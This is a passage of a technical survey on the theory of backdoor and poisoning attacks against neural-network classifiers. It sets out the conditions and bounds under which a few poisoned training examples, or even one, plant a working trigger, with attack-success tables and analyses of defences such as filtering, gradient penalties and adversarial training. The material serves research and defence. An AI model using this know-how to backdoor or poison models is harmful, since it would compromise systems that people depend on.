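A clean-label attacker can't label other images as trucks, so every training image with a trigger really is a truck. A network can label them all correctly by recognising trucks and ignoring the trigger. It then has no training error but a trigger error of 90%. To bound the trigger error, Yu and colleagues need conditions that make the network use the trigger and apply it to other kinds of image.

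The conditions compare the victim's network f with a reference network g, in practice one trained on clean data. Let f_ℓ(x) and g_ℓ(x) be the probabilities that f and g give to the label ℓ on input x. The difference u(x) = f_ℓ(x) − g_ℓ(x) measures how much more strongly the poisoned network favours "truck" than the clean one does.

- **Adversarial condition:** the average of g_ℓ(x + t(x)) over truck images is at most a. The trigger makes the clean network stop recognising trucks, so the poisoned network can't rely on the usual features of a truck.
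- **Similarity condition:** P[t(x) ∈ A | y ≠ ℓ] ≤ λ · P[t(x) ∈ A | y = ℓ] for every set A of patterns. Triggers for other images must resemble those for trucks. If all images get the same trigger, λ is 1.
- **Shortcut condition:** the average of |u(t(x)) − u(x + t(x))| over all images is at most τ. The change that poisoning makes must be about the same whether the network sees the bare trigger or the trigger on top of an image.

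An attacker couldn't usefully meet the shortcut condition by leaving the network unchanged. If f were the same as g, u would be zero everywhere and τ would be zero. But f would fail on the poisoned trucks, as g does, and its training loss would be high.

### From poisoned trucks to every other image

The proof follows the value of u from the training images to the images that the attacker wants to misclassify:

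1. The poisoned training images are a random sample of trucks with triggers. If f fits them well, a standard bound shows that f_ℓ(x + t(x)) is close to 1 on new trucks too.
2. By the adversarial condition, g_ℓ is small on these trucks, so u is close to 1.
3. By the shortcut condition, u is also close to 1 on the bare triggers made for trucks.
4. By the similarity condition, the same holds for the bare triggers made for other images, except that any shortfall may grow by a factor of λ.
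5. Applying the shortcut condition again gives a value of u close to 1 on other images with their triggers. Since f_ℓ is never smaller than u, the network gives those images the label "truck" with high probability.

The appendix gives explicit constants. With R for the Rademacher complexity of the class on truck images, the bound is

trigger error ≤ 2λ · [ (2 · training loss + 4R)/η + √(ln(2/δ)/(nη)) + τ/κ + a ] + 2τ + 2(λ − 1)κ

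The training loss here is the average cross-entropy on S′, which also penalises correct answers given with low confidence. The short form of the theorem treats κ as a constant, so it has 1/α where this form has 1/η.

The factor 1/η arises because the poisoned images are a small part of the training set. Suppose the average training loss is 0.001 nats. At worst, all of it comes from the 500 poisoned images, whose average loss is then 0.1. The proof uses only 250 of them, which doubles the worst-case average to 0.2. The step from probabilities to predictions doubles it again, to 0.4, because f can choose another label only if f_ℓ is at most one half. The training loss therefore contributes 40 percentage points to the bound, and would contribute 80 if α were halved.

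Those 40 points are for a perfect trigger, with a = τ = 0 and λ = 1. The square-root term adds another 17 points. The complexity term adds the most, even in the appendix's intermediate formula, which replaces 4R/η with twice the complexity on 250 examples. For a class of only a million classifiers, the standard estimate of that complexity is 33%, which contributes 133 points. The bound for a deep network is far higher.

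The shortcut condition is also hard to establish in advance, because it depends on the victim's trained network. Yu and colleagues show that it can follow if adding the trigger makes the poisoned images separable from the clean ones by a flat boundary. Their proof assumes that u responds strongly to such patterns, which they prove only when u is a linear function or an increasing function of one. Even then, the sampling term in their result allows τ to be 0.39 in the running example. The trigger bound multiplies τ by 22, so this term alone adds about 860 percentage points to the bound.

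A smaller bound would help only the attacker, since it would guarantee that the backdoor works. A trigger that fails the conditions may still be harmful, because the theorem gives no lower bound on the trigger error.

### Testing the conditions on CIFAR-10

Yu and colleagues compared several kinds of trigger on ResNet-18, poisoning 1% of the training images. They couldn't measure the conditions exactly, so they used two substitutes. For the adversarial condition, they measured the loss of a cleanly trained network on images with triggers, where a high loss favours the attacker. For the shortcut condition, they trained a two-layer network to separate images with triggers from clean ones, where a low loss favours the attacker. They judged similarity from how they had made each trigger.

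The losses in the table are for triggers that change each colour value by at most 16 levels out of 255. The success rate is 100% minus the trigger error.

| Trigger | Loss of clean network | Loss when separating images | Success, 16 levels | Success, 32 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same random noise on every image | 2.40 | 0.014 | 12% | 99% |
| Same adversarial noise on every image | 2.92 | 0.002 | 51% | 92% |
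| Different adversarial noise on each image | 8.92 | 1.27 | 22% | 80% |
| Shortcut noise | 1.19 | 0.0001 | 30% | 93% |
| Combined adversarial and shortcut noise | 6.53 | 0.001 | 93% | 99% |

Because 10% of the test images already have the target label, a success rate of 12% means the attack has hardly worked. The adversarial noise that differs between images fools the clean network but is a poor shortcut. Its separation loss of 1.27 is close to the 1.39 a network would get by guessing. Shortcut noise is easy to separate but doesn't fool the clean network much. At 16 levels, these two triggers reach only 22% and 30%, while the combination reaches 93%. VGG-16 shows a similar pattern, at 44%, 33% and 91%.

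This supports using the conditions as a guide to which faint triggers work. They are less informative for stronger triggers. At 32 levels, even random noise succeeds 99% of the time, though its measured losses also improve. Adversarial noise that differs between images still fails the similarity condition at that strength, yet it succeeds 80% of the time.

Another experiment by Yu and colleagues bears more directly on the shortcut condition. They gave the poisoned network bare triggers, with no photograph underneath. With triggers of 8 levels and 1% poison, ResNet-18 assigned the target label to 92% of the bare triggers but only 33% of the test images with triggers. It had learned the trigger, but the rest of the image often outweighed it. This suggests a large τ, unless the clean network's outputs differ in a similar way between bare triggers and images. At 16 levels, the figures were 100%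 and 93%.

The share of poisoned images, η, also mattered most for faint triggers. Raising η from 0.6% to 2% increased the success rate from 14% to 47% at 8 levels, and from 86% to 94% at 16. Poisoning more images reduced the trigger error, as the bound would suggest, but the measured errors were far below what the bound can guarantee.

### What happens under defences

In the same paper, Yu and colleagues tested the combined trigger against six defences, again with ResNet-18, 1% poison and 16 levels. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 93% of the time and the network's clean accuracy was 91%. They also tested versions of the attack that they had adapted to four of the defences.

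| Defence | Success | Clean accuracy | Success of adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training at 8 levels | 15% | 83% | 34% |
| Strong random changes to training images | 40% | 91% | 66% |
| Scale-Up, which looks for suspicious inputs | 32% | 80% | not tested |
| SGD with differential privacy | 12% | 77% | 52% |
| Removing fine detail from images | 28% | 88% | 62% |
| Further training on clean images | 13% | 89% | not tested |

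Further training on clean images nearly eliminated the backdoor and reduced accuracy by only two points, but it requires data that the attacker hasn't tampered with. Adversarial training and differential privacy were almost as effective against the original attack but reduced accuracy much more. The adapted attack recovered part of its success in every case tested. Seven earlier clean-label attacks, limited to the same 16 levels, also had low success rates against these defences, between 9% and 37%.

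Yu and colleagues attribute the weakness of their attack partly to their theory, which they developed mainly for ordinary training. The table doesn't give a defender a guarantee, because an attacker might adapt more effectively than Yu and colleagues did.

### Was this the first bound for backdoors?

Manoj and Blum (2021) proved in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* that a learner can end up with both a small clean error and a small trigger error. They studied linear classifiers whose training data leave some directions of the input space unused. The attacker places the trigger in one of these directions, and the poisoned examples carry the wrong label. Yu and colleagues later wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had established a generalisation bound for backdoor attacks, which is too broad given this earlier result.

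In Manoj and Blum's setting, a learner that fits all the training data perfectly needs on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε clean examples to reach a clean error of ε, where d is the VC dimension and δ is the failure probability. It needs the same order of poisoned examples to reach a trigger error of ε, which they measure only on inputs whose true label isn't the target. These generalisation guarantees cover both of the attacker's aims, but not clean-label attacks or deep networks. Manoj and Blum also introduced memorisation capacity, a measure of how much room a hypothesis class leaves for a backdoor.

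Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, proved finite-sample upper and lower bounds on a poisoned model's expected loss, both on clean inputs and on inputs with the trigger. Their attacker adds one constant trigger to a random share of the inputs and gives them all the target label. The bounds depend on the share of poisoned data, the size and direction of the trigger, and the distribution of the clean data. For a trigger of fixed size, the attacker's best direction is the one in which the density of clean data falls fastest. Defenders need a lower bound on the loss with the trigger, but this one assumes that the density falls steadily with distance from the centre of each class.

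Yu and colleagues' paper cites neither of these works. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, presented at the same conference, Li and Liu (2024) separately analysed attacks that change labels.

Yu and colleagues appear to have been the first to bound the errors on both clean and poisoned data for clean-label backdoors in general neural networks, using the training error on the poisoned set. The clean-label case is harder because no training example shows the trigger on an image from outside the target class. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) has since extended similar guarantees to generated training images.

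## When a backdoor is possible and how many poisoned examples it needs

Yu and colleagues' bounds apply to a network that already fits the poisoned training set, and they become useless when the poisoning budget η is very small. They also don't show whether a learning problem allows a backdoor. For two-label problems, Manoj and Blum proved that this depends on whether the hypothesis class can give arbitrary labels to inputs that the clean distribution never produces. The number of poisoned examples needed depends more on the learner and on how strong the trigger may be, and for some linear models one example is enough.

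### A pixel that is always black

Suppose a linear classifier separates ships from trucks by adding up weighted pixel values and labelling an image "truck" when the total is positive. Suppose also that one corner pixel is black in every clean image. Its value is then always 0, so its weight has no effect on those images.

An attacker takes some ship images, sets the corner pixel to 1 and labels them "truck". The learner can fit these examples by giving the corner pixel a large positive weight and leaving its other weights unchanged. If no ship scores below −5, a weight of 6 makes the learner label every ship with the bright pixel "truck", without changing any prediction on clean images.

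The same attack works along any direction in which the clean data don't vary. If inputs have p coordinates but all clean inputs lie in a subspace of dimension q, there are p − q independent unused directions. The attacker doesn't need to know the subspace. Manoj and Blum show that a random direction works with high probability when p is at least of order q ln(q/δ)/m², where m is the margin between the two labels. Most of a random trigger then lies outside the subspace.

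### Memorisation capacity

Manoj and Blum assume that some classifier h\* in the class H labels every input correctly. The memorisation capacity is the largest number of non-empty, non-overlapping sets of inputs for which H has this flexibility: for every way of assigning one label to each set, some classifier in H

- gives every input in each set the assigned label, and
- agrees with h\* on inputs from D with probability 1.

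Each of these sets must have probability zero under D. One suitable classifier labels the whole set "ship" and another labels it "truck", and both agree with h\* on clean data. The capacity can't exceed the VC dimension, because H can label any collection of one input from each set in every possible way.

For a backdoor, the relevant sets are those that an allowed trigger can produce, such as all ships with a bright corner pixel. A trigger is allowed if it doesn't change the true label of clean inputs. Counting only these sets, Manoj and Blum prove two theorems about a learner that fits its training data perfectly:

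- If the capacity is at least 1, some allowed trigger gives a successful backdoor, however many clean examples the learner has.
- If the capacity is zero, no allowed trigger does.

A capacity of k lets the attacker plant k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger and target label.

For linear classifiers with p − q unused directions, the capacity is at least p − q. The capacity is zero for linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin if the clean data fill a convex region, because any two different boundaries disagree on a wedge of inputs with positive probability. But a backdoor can sometimes exist even when the data cover every possible input. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true label switches once, and the learner's classifiers may switch up to five times. The capacity is then at least 2, because changing the label of a single point takes two switches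 and a single point has probability zero.

The zero-capacity theorem gives less protection than it seems to, because very faint noise in the corner pixel could reduce the capacity to zero. If the noise is around 0.001, a weight of 6 on that pixel moves clean scores by only about 0.006, so almost no clean image changes its label and the trigger still works. With enough clean data, a learner that fits every example perfectly would run into contradictions, but 50,000 images might not contain any.

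### Why the construction needs many poisoned examples

Manoj and Blum's guarantee requires on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε poisoned examples for a trigger error of ε. This number doesn't depend on the amount of clean data, so the poisoned fraction η can be arbitrarily small in a large training set. But the number can be large. For linear classifiers on CIFAR-10 images, where d is 3,073, a trigger error of 10% takes about 30,000 poisoned images, ignoring constants.

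The corner pixel shows why one poisoned example may not be enough. Suppose the learner has fixed all the other weights and gives the pixel the smallest weight that fits the poisoned ships. That weight is just large enough for the poisoned ship with the lowest score, so the trigger fails on any new ship that scores lower. With k poisoned ships, a new ship has the lowest score with probability 1/(k + 1). An expected trigger error of 1% therefore requires 99 poisoned ships.

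Manoj and Blum's bound is larger because it has to cover every learner that fits the training data, including one that rearranges all its weights. That many examples are sufficient, but a particular learner may need far fewer. An attacker who can make the trigger stronger at test time than in training can also use fewer examples, since a brighter pixel would compensate for the lower scores.

### Filtering and robust training

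A learner who knows the set of possible triggers can test for poison by training a classifier to be robust to those triggers. The true classifier has no robust error on clean data. But if the data includes poisoned ships labelled "truck", a classifier that recognises ships under every trigger must disagree with those labels, which counts as error.

If the lowest achievable robust training error is high, the learner can therefore reject the training data as corrupted. If it is low, the resulting classifier resists all the triggers in the set. Manoj and Blum prove that this takes on the order of (d_r + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples, where d_r is the VC dimension of the patterns of robust mistakes. This dimension can be infinite even when d is 1, but for linear classifiers with p coordinates and suitable triggers it is at most p + 1. In a test on MNIST, robust training error rose with the share of poisoned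 images, and classifiers with low robust training error also had low robust test error.

Manoj and Blum then compare two tasks: filtering the training set until robust training works on what remains, and learning a robust classifier by any method. They show that a solution to either one gives a solution to the other:

- **From filtering to robust learning:** up to a third of the training set may be bad. The filter must keep at least a share 1 − ε of the clean examples, and some classifier must have a robust error of order ε on the remaining set. Robust training on that set then gives a robust error of order ε on new data.
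- **From robust learning to filtering:** up to a sixth of the training set may be bad, and the learner must be able to cope with twice the actual share. Its output then makes it possible to select a subset on which robust training succeeds.

Manoj and Blum attribute the factor of two to their proof. Both results assume that ε is at most 10%, there are enough clean examples, d_r is finite and the learner knows the trigger set. The equivalence is about the amount of data needed, and it extends to computing time only if robust training is efficient, which is true for linear classifiers with some trigger sets. The equivalence supports the common strategy of looking for bad examples, but it doesn't provide an efficient way to filter them out.

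A linear learner can sometimes detect short triggers with an ordinary margin condition. Suppose the clean data have a margin of m and the trigger is no longer than m. The learner limits its weights to length 1/m and requires every truck to score at least 1 and every ship at most −1. Adding the trigger changes a score by at most m/m = 1, so a ship that scores −1 or less can score at most 0 once poisoned, which is below the +1 required for its new label of truck. With enough clean and poisoned examples, no permitted classifier fits the training set, and this failure reveals the contamination.

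### Bounds for directions with little variation

Real data usually vary at least slightly in every direction. Wang and colleagues give statistical bounds for both clean and triggered inputs. They measure how often clean inputs vary as far as the trigger would move them. The poisoned model estimates the probability of each of two labels, and the loss compares these estimates with the correct probabilities.

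If the loss is the absolute difference between the two probabilities, the upper bounds become

clean loss ≤ (R + h)/(1 − η)

trigger loss ≤ (R + h)/η

R is the model's expected loss on new data from the poisoned mixture. The other term, h, is the probability that a clean input lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from its class centre, measured along the trigger's direction. For most standard learners, R shrinks with more data, while h depends only on the trigger and the clean distribution. The bounds also require a long trigger if it points from the target class towards the other class. A trigger that points straight from the target class's centre to the other centre must be at least four times as long as the distance between them.

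The lower bounds for the same loss are

clean loss ≥ c₁ηg − c₂R

trigger loss ≥ c₁(1 − η)g − c₂R

where c₁ and c₂ depend on the clean data, and g is the lowest density of the non-target class in a small region about one trigger length from that class's centre. If clean inputs are common there, the model receives conflicting labels for similar inputs. More data can't resolve this conflict, so at least one of the attacker's two aims suffers. The proof shows that both losses stay above zero as R vanishes. A defender could use the second lower bound, but would have to know the constants.

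A larger η helps the attacker with the trigger loss but worsens the bound on the clean loss. With R = 0.1% and η = 1%, R contributes 10 percentage points to the trigger bound and only 0.1 to the clean bound.

The direction of the trigger can matter even more. Suppose the clean data are Gaussian and a trigger of length 4 is perpendicular to the line between the class centres. If the data have a standard deviation of 1 in the trigger's direction, 32% of clean inputs lie at least 1 from the centre in that direction. With η = 1%, h alone then adds 3,200 percentage points to the trigger bound. If the standard deviation is 0.25, only 0.006% lie that far away, and h adds 0.6 percentage points. Wang and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian data, the best trigger of a given length points in the direction of lowest variance.

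They also estimate the minimum trigger length for a fixed η. A Gaussian tail shrinks roughly like exp(−c‖t‖²) as the trigger's length ‖t‖ grows. For the tail to shrink as fast as a clean loss that falls like a power of 1/n, the trigger's length must grow like √(ln n). Increasing the data a hundredfold, from 50,000 to 5 million examples, increases the required length by only about 19%. If the data don't vary in some direction, a trigger of any positive length works in that direction.

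In these asymptotic results, a backdoor "works" if both losses fall as fast as the clean model's loss, but only up to a constant factor. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) point out in *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with a single poison sample* that this factor may be so large that there is no useful bound on the trigger loss.

### Experiments with stronger triggers

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of trigger strength with BadNets attacks on ResNet, using a poisoning budget of 5%. The trigger was a 2 × 2 patch on MNIST images and a 3 × 3 patch on CIFAR-10 images, and its strength was set by a pixel value between 0 and 255.

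| Pixel value | MNIST, clean accuracy | MNIST, attack success | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 72% | 82% | 51% |
| 3 | 89% | 91% | 81% | 62% |
| 10 | 98% | 97% | 87% | 80% |
| 15 | 99% | 97% | 90% | 87% |
| 30 | 99% | 99% | 93% | 99% |

Stronger triggers improved both clean accuracy and attack success, as the bounds suggest. A faint trigger leaves the poisoned images close to clean images with different labels, which also harms predictions on clean images.

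To test the effect of trigger direction, Wang and colleagues simulated two Gaussian classes with 100 training examples and η = 20%. The variance was 3 along the line between the centres and 0.5 at right angles to it. For triggers of lengths 1, 3 and 5, the trigger error was lowest when the trigger was at right angles to the line, the direction with the lowest variance.

The image evidence on direction is less convincing. On CIFAR-10, three newer attacks produced larger relative changes than BadNets in low-variance dimensions. But Wang and colleagues divided the changes by the standard deviation, so an equal change in every dimension would also look largest where variance is low.

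### Generative models

The theorem about directions without variation extends to models that generate an output for each input. The attacker adds the trigger to some inputs and pairs them with outputs from a distribution it chooses. If clean inputs are constant in the trigger's direction, a trigger of any positive length lets the model learn both the clean task and the backdoor, in the same asymptotic sense as before. The proof assumes that the learner generalises as well on the poisoned mixture as it would on clean data.

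Wang and colleagues tried this on a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The model took a digit label and produced an MNIST-like image. They added an eleventh label, "10", and paired it with images of the digit 7 that had a square patch in the corner. The mean squared error between the generated and intended images was below 0.01 for both the new label and the ordinary ones.

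A second test used the word "Brunson" as the trigger in text that a model had to translate. The attacker's chosen word appeared in more than 96% of the triggered translations, while BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, fell by 0.3%. The clean data didn't use either trigger. The experiments are consistent with the theorem but don't test how much variation in the inputs would stop the attack.

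### Why averages can't explain a single poisoned example

With one poisoned example, η is 1/n, so Wang and colleagues' upper bound multiplies R by n. With 50,000 examples, this term stays under 100% only if R is below 0.002%. Even if R is d/n, the realizable rate for clean learning, the term is d, however much data there is.

Yu and colleagues' trigger bound has the same problem because it divides the training loss by η. An average loss of 0.001 nats over 50,000 images adds up to 50 nats. All 50 nats could come from the one poisoned image, in which case the model would have learned almost nothing from that image. The bounds can't distinguish this case from a successful attack because they use only the average. Proving that one example is enough requires looking at how a particular learner handles that example. Wang and colleagues had left open the question of when an attack can succeed as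 η goes to zero.

### One poisoned example in a linear model

Peinemann and colleagues propose the one-poison hypothesis, that an attacker who doesn't know the whole training set can plant a backdoor in any machine-learning model with a single poisoned example. The trigger should always work, and the effect on clean performance should be small. They proved versions of this for linear classification and linear regression. A revised version of their paper, *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, also covers certain neural networks. Hoang had already shown that one example is enough for linear and logistic regression if the attacker knows every training example.

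The classification result is easiest to see with an unused direction. Let the labels be +1 and −1, and suppose the learner minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y(w·x))

The first term favours short weights. The second penalises every example that scores less than 1 on the correct side, and C sets the balance between the two terms. The attacker places one example of length r in the unused direction and labels it +1. If a is the weight in that direction, the only parts of the objective that depend on a are

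½a² + C max(0, 1 − ar)

When r is greater than 1/√C, the minimum is at a = 1/r, which gives the poisoned example a score of 1. At test time, adding z times the poisoned example to an input raises that input's score by z. If every clean input scores above −5, a trigger equal to five times the poisoned example makes all their scores positive.

The clean inputs have no component in the poisoned direction, so the new weight never affects them. The learner in effect solves two separate problems and adds the solutions, so the poisoned model gives exactly the same output on every clean input as a model trained without the poisoned example. When Peinemann and colleagues added an unused coordinate in their experiments, the outputs of the two models agreed to two decimal places on 100 test inputs.

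This attack needs only one poisoned example because the learner is regularised and the trigger is stronger at test time than in training. Manoj and Blum's result covers any learner that fits the training data, but it assumes the trigger stays the same.

### When the clean data use every direction

Clean data that vary in the attack direction can move the weight away from the value the attacker wants. In the first version of the proof, the attacker makes the poisoned example long enough to outweigh the clean data, which requires knowing the mean and variance of their total length in one direction.

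The revised version uses a random direction, so the attacker needs only the number of examples, the details of the training procedure and an upper limit X on the length of clean inputs. For regression, the attacker must also be able to query the trained model, to adjust the trigger until it produces an exact value. In the experiments, attackers who used the labels instead of querying the model had comparable errors.

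A random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly at right angles to any fixed input. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with 3,072 numbers each, there is about a 97% chance that none of the cosines between the direction and the images exceeds 0.09 in absolute value. But a guarantee has to allow for the effects of all the clean images adding up in the same direction. In linear classification, the poisoned example might then have to be about 50,000 × 0.09 = 4,500 times as long as the longest clean image, which would make it easy to detect.

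In practice the pulls largely cancel. Peinemann and colleagues tested seven data sets, including CIFAR-10, where the task was to separate vehicles from animals. One poisoned example was enough for perfect attack accuracy on the classification tasks, with at most a modest loss on clean data. On CIFAR-10, the poisoned example was no longer than the longest clean image, but the trigger at test time was about four times as long. Adding a trigger of that size would probably push colour values outside the range that an image file can store. On Spambase, a spam-detection data set, both the poisoned example and the trigger were of normal length.

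For clean error in general, Peinemann and colleagues adapt Wang and colleagues' upper bound and get

clean loss ≤ R/(1 − 1/n)

For 50,000 examples, the factor is 1.00002. The extra term h disappears because all the poison sits at one point where clean data almost never fall. The bound still depends on R being small. It also treats the training set as n independent draws from a mixture in which the poison has probability 1/n, so about 37% of such training sets contain no poison. If the poison had probability 5/n, fewer than 1% would contain none, and the factor would be 1.0001.

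### One poisoned example in a ReLU network

The revised proof covers ReLU networks of any fixed depth without bias terms (the constants usually added at each layer). It assumes squared loss, very wide layers and weights that stay close to their random starting values. Under these conditions, inputs that start nearly at right angles remain distinguishable as they pass through the layers. A sufficiently long poisoned example then has more influence on its own output than all the clean examples combined, and training eventually makes the network's output on it positive.

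Triggering the backdoor relies on a simple property. Without bias terms, multiplying the input of a ReLU network by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. If x_p is the poisoned example and z is the strength of the trigger, then

f(x + z·x_p) = z · f(x_p + x/z)

For large z, x/z is so small that the network's output is close to its output on x_p, which is positive. The output on the triggered input is therefore also positive, whatever x was. This argument holds only if the network varies smoothly enough near x_p and its output there stays positive until the end of training.

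Peinemann and colleagues tested networks with three hidden layers on MNIST and Covertype, a forest data set, and networks with five on CIFAR-10. The results are evidence that the attack works beyond linear models, but they don't prove the hypothesis for any model. Bias terms break the scaling property, and weights in ordinary networks often move far from their starting values.

### Convolutional networks and the adaptability hypothesis

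Li and Liu analyse how a two-layer convolutional network learns the trigger during training. As Peinemann and colleagues summarise, the network has more parameters than it needs, and each input consists of patches with Gaussian noise. Li and Liu bound both clean accuracy and attack success when the number of poisoned examples grows more slowly than the training set. The poisoned share can therefore shrink towards zero, but this result is weaker than a guarantee for one poisoned example. The patch-based inputs are also much simpler than photographs.

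Xian and colleagues proposed the adaptability hypothesis in 2023. According to Wang and colleagues, it holds that a good backdoor should change the model's predictions as little as possible, which favours triggers that move inputs far from the clean data. Xian and colleagues also studied kernel smoothing, which predicts a label by averaging the labels of training examples, with more weight on nearby ones. They proved that for Gaussian data and very large samples, a strong trigger can make up for a small poisoned share, with no failures on triggered inputs and no harm to clean predictions. If the trigger moves an input far enough from the clean data, almost all the weight goes to poisoned examples, even if there are few of them.

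### Poison in kernel regression

A longer trigger helps only in some models. In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, Granziol (2026) analysed kernel ridge regression, which can model very wide networks. This method predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, and a penalty of strength λ keeps the weights small. For the Gaussian kernel, the similarity of two inputs at distance r is exp(−r²/(2L²)), where L is a length scale.

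Suppose k poisoned examples with the target label +1 lie almost on top of one another and dominate the prediction for a triggered input. They shift that prediction by

exp(−r²/(2L²)) · k/(nλ + k)

where r is now the distance from the triggered input to the poisoned cluster. With 50,000 examples and λ = 0.001, nλ is 50. If the triggered input is very close to the cluster, one poisoned example produces only 2% of the largest possible shift, 50 produce half of it and 500 produce 91%. Half the maximum always takes a poisoned share of about λ. A single example can't compensate by being longer, because this kernel limits every similarity to 1.

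Granziol also examined detecting backdoors with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. A backdoor can show up as a direction with unusually high curvature. The part of this curvature that Granziol analyses equals the squared shift times r²/L⁴. At r = 0.1L, the shift is 99.5% of its value at r = 0, but this part of the curvature is about 37 times smaller than at r = L. The attack can therefore work while this sign of it disappears. The calculation leaves out the other part of the Hessian, so some methods based on curvature could still detect the backdoor.

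As a defence, Granziol penalises large gradients of the loss with respect to the input. In kernel regression, this always makes the training data harder to fit. For the Gaussian kernel, it also acts like a larger length scale, which Granziol argues makes it harder for triggered inputs to count as near copies of the poison. But a larger length scale makes the same distance relatively smaller, which seems to make it easier. The experiments are better evidence for the defence. The table gives results for a 110-layer network on CIFAR images, with random changes to the training images and η = 2%.

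| Penalty strength | Accuracy, 90 epochs | Attack success, 90 epochs | Accuracy, 450 epochs | Attack success, 450 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2% | 6.6% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

The strongest penalty nearly stops the attack when training lasts 90 epochs, but longer training restores most of the attack's success. Short training with the middle penalty and long training with the strongest penalty both reach about 79% accuracy, with almost the same attack success.

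Granziol and Flynn earlier used random matrix theory, which studies large matrices with random entries, to analyse poisoned models. For random data with random labels, they derived the mean and variance of a poisoned model's predictions from the share of poisoned examples and the strength of regularisation.

### What a defender can use

The unused-direction results suggest that the owner of a linear model who has trustworthy data can find the directions in which those data vary, then remove everything else from each input before classifying it. This removes a trigger that lies entirely in unused directions. Wang and colleagues' bounds suggest removing directions of very low variance too, which would force the attacker to use a longer trigger. The suspect training set is unreliable for estimating these directions, because the poison may make an unused direction look used. A deep network that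 can fit random labels probably has plenty of memorisation capacity for a backdoor, so the zero-capacity theorem is unlikely to protect it.

A small poisoned share does not guarantee safety either. Checking input lengths would help against some one-example attacks. On CIFAR-10, a trigger four times as long as the longest clean image makes every triggered input at least three times as long as that image, so the owner could reject them. The check would miss poison and triggers of ordinary length, like those in the Spambase experiment.

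Manoj and Blum's equivalence gives a reason to work on filters, but the owner needs a list of possible triggers that includes the real one. The margin condition needs only a limit on the trigger's length, but it applies only to linear classifiers. Granziol's gradient penalty needs neither the list nor the limit, but it lowers accuracy and has no guarantee for a trained deep network. In Granziol's experiments, the attack started to work at lower poison rates than the trigger needed to show up in the Hessian, so failing to find a trigger there doesn't show that a model is safe.

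## When training data and test inputs are both attacked

A backdoor works only on inputs that carry the planted trigger. An attacker who can tamper with both the training data and the test inputs may not need a trigger. Poisoning can leave most inputs close to points that the classifier gets wrong, and the attacker can then search for a small change to each test input that causes an error, as with ordinary adversarial examples.

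For a small class of classifiers, defending against both attacks costs little more than defending against one. The additive bound for indiscriminate poisoning also holds for the robust error, written rob:

rob_D(f) ≤ rob_S′(f) + η + ε

In the earlier example with a million classifiers and 50,000 images, the limit on robust error is therefore also 4.3%. But the bound is useless if no classifier in the class is robust, or if the attacker slightly alters every training image, which makes η 100%.

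### Deleting a few training examples

Diochnos and colleagues prove that a combined attack can defeat every learner, even if the attacker only deletes correctly labelled training examples. Suppose the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution in p dimensions, and the class contains all linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin. Two of these classifiers disagree only on a wedge of inputs with probability η, and either could be the true one. The attacker deletes every training example in the wedge, about ηn examples. Both classifiers then fit the remaining data equally well, so in one of the two cases the learner is wrong on at least half of the wedge. Collecting more data doesn't help if the attacker can still delete the same share.

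With η = 0.1%, the attacker deletes about 50 of 50,000 training examples and causes an error of only 0.05%. However, high-dimensional Gaussian data are concentrated, meaning that almost every input is close to any set of non-negligible probability. By a standard inequality for Gaussian distributions, at least 99% of inputs lie within a distance of 5.6 of a misclassified one. An input with 3,072 coordinates typically has length 55, so changing test inputs by about a tenth of their length raises the error to at least 99%. The distance needed grows only like √ln(1/η), so the attack still works with a very small η if the training set is large.

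The general theorem covers other concentrated distributions and any class containing pairs of classifiers that disagree on suitably small sets. The attacker knows the distribution and the true classifier. For the same problems, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the dimension when the attacker changes only the test inputs, and no number is enough when the attacker also poisons the training data.

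These results use a different definition of a mistake. The robust error used so far compares f(x′) with y, the label of the original input, whereas Diochnos and colleagues compare f(x′) with the true label of x′ itself. The true classifier never makes a mistake under their definition, but its robust error under the usual definition is almost 100% in the Gaussian example, because nearly every input lies within 5.6 of the true boundary.

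The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the positive results for robust learning. Those results assume clean training data and guarantee a robust error close to the lowest in the class, which here is almost 100%. The additive bound also holds, but the robust error on the sample is close to 100%. A learner can't apply the same argument to the other definition, because it would need the true labels of altered inputs that aren't in its training data.

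The two definitions agree when no allowed change alters the true label, as with faint noise on photographs. But in that case the inputs can't be as concentrated as the proof requires. If an attacker could move 99% of images into any set with a probability of 0.05%, an allowed change could turn almost every truck into a ship. Diochnos and colleagues leave open whether a similar result holds for the usual definition.

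### Noise on every training image

Some attackers add faint noise to every training image and leave the labels correct. The attacker may be the owner of the images, who wants to stop others from training on them. Images altered for this purpose are called unlearnable examples. An attack that lowers ordinary test accuracy in this way is called an availability attack or a delusive attack.

*Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) tested six such attacks on CIFAR-10, with changes of at most 8 colour levels out of 255. The accuracy of an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 fell from 95% to between 9% and 61%. One attack added the same random pattern to every image with a given label, and accuracy fell to 10%, apparently because the network learned the patterns instead of the objects.

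A low training error doesn't rule out such an attack. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) reports that a network can fit the altered images almost perfectly and still do as badly on their original versions as on new images.

Adversarial training helps for a simple geometric reason. Suppose the attacker moves each training input xᵢ by at most r, to xᵢ′. Then xᵢ lies within r of xᵢ′, so a classifier that is right everywhere within r of xᵢ′ is also right at xᵢ. Counting mistakes over the whole sample gives

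err_S(f) ≤ rob_S′(f) at radius r

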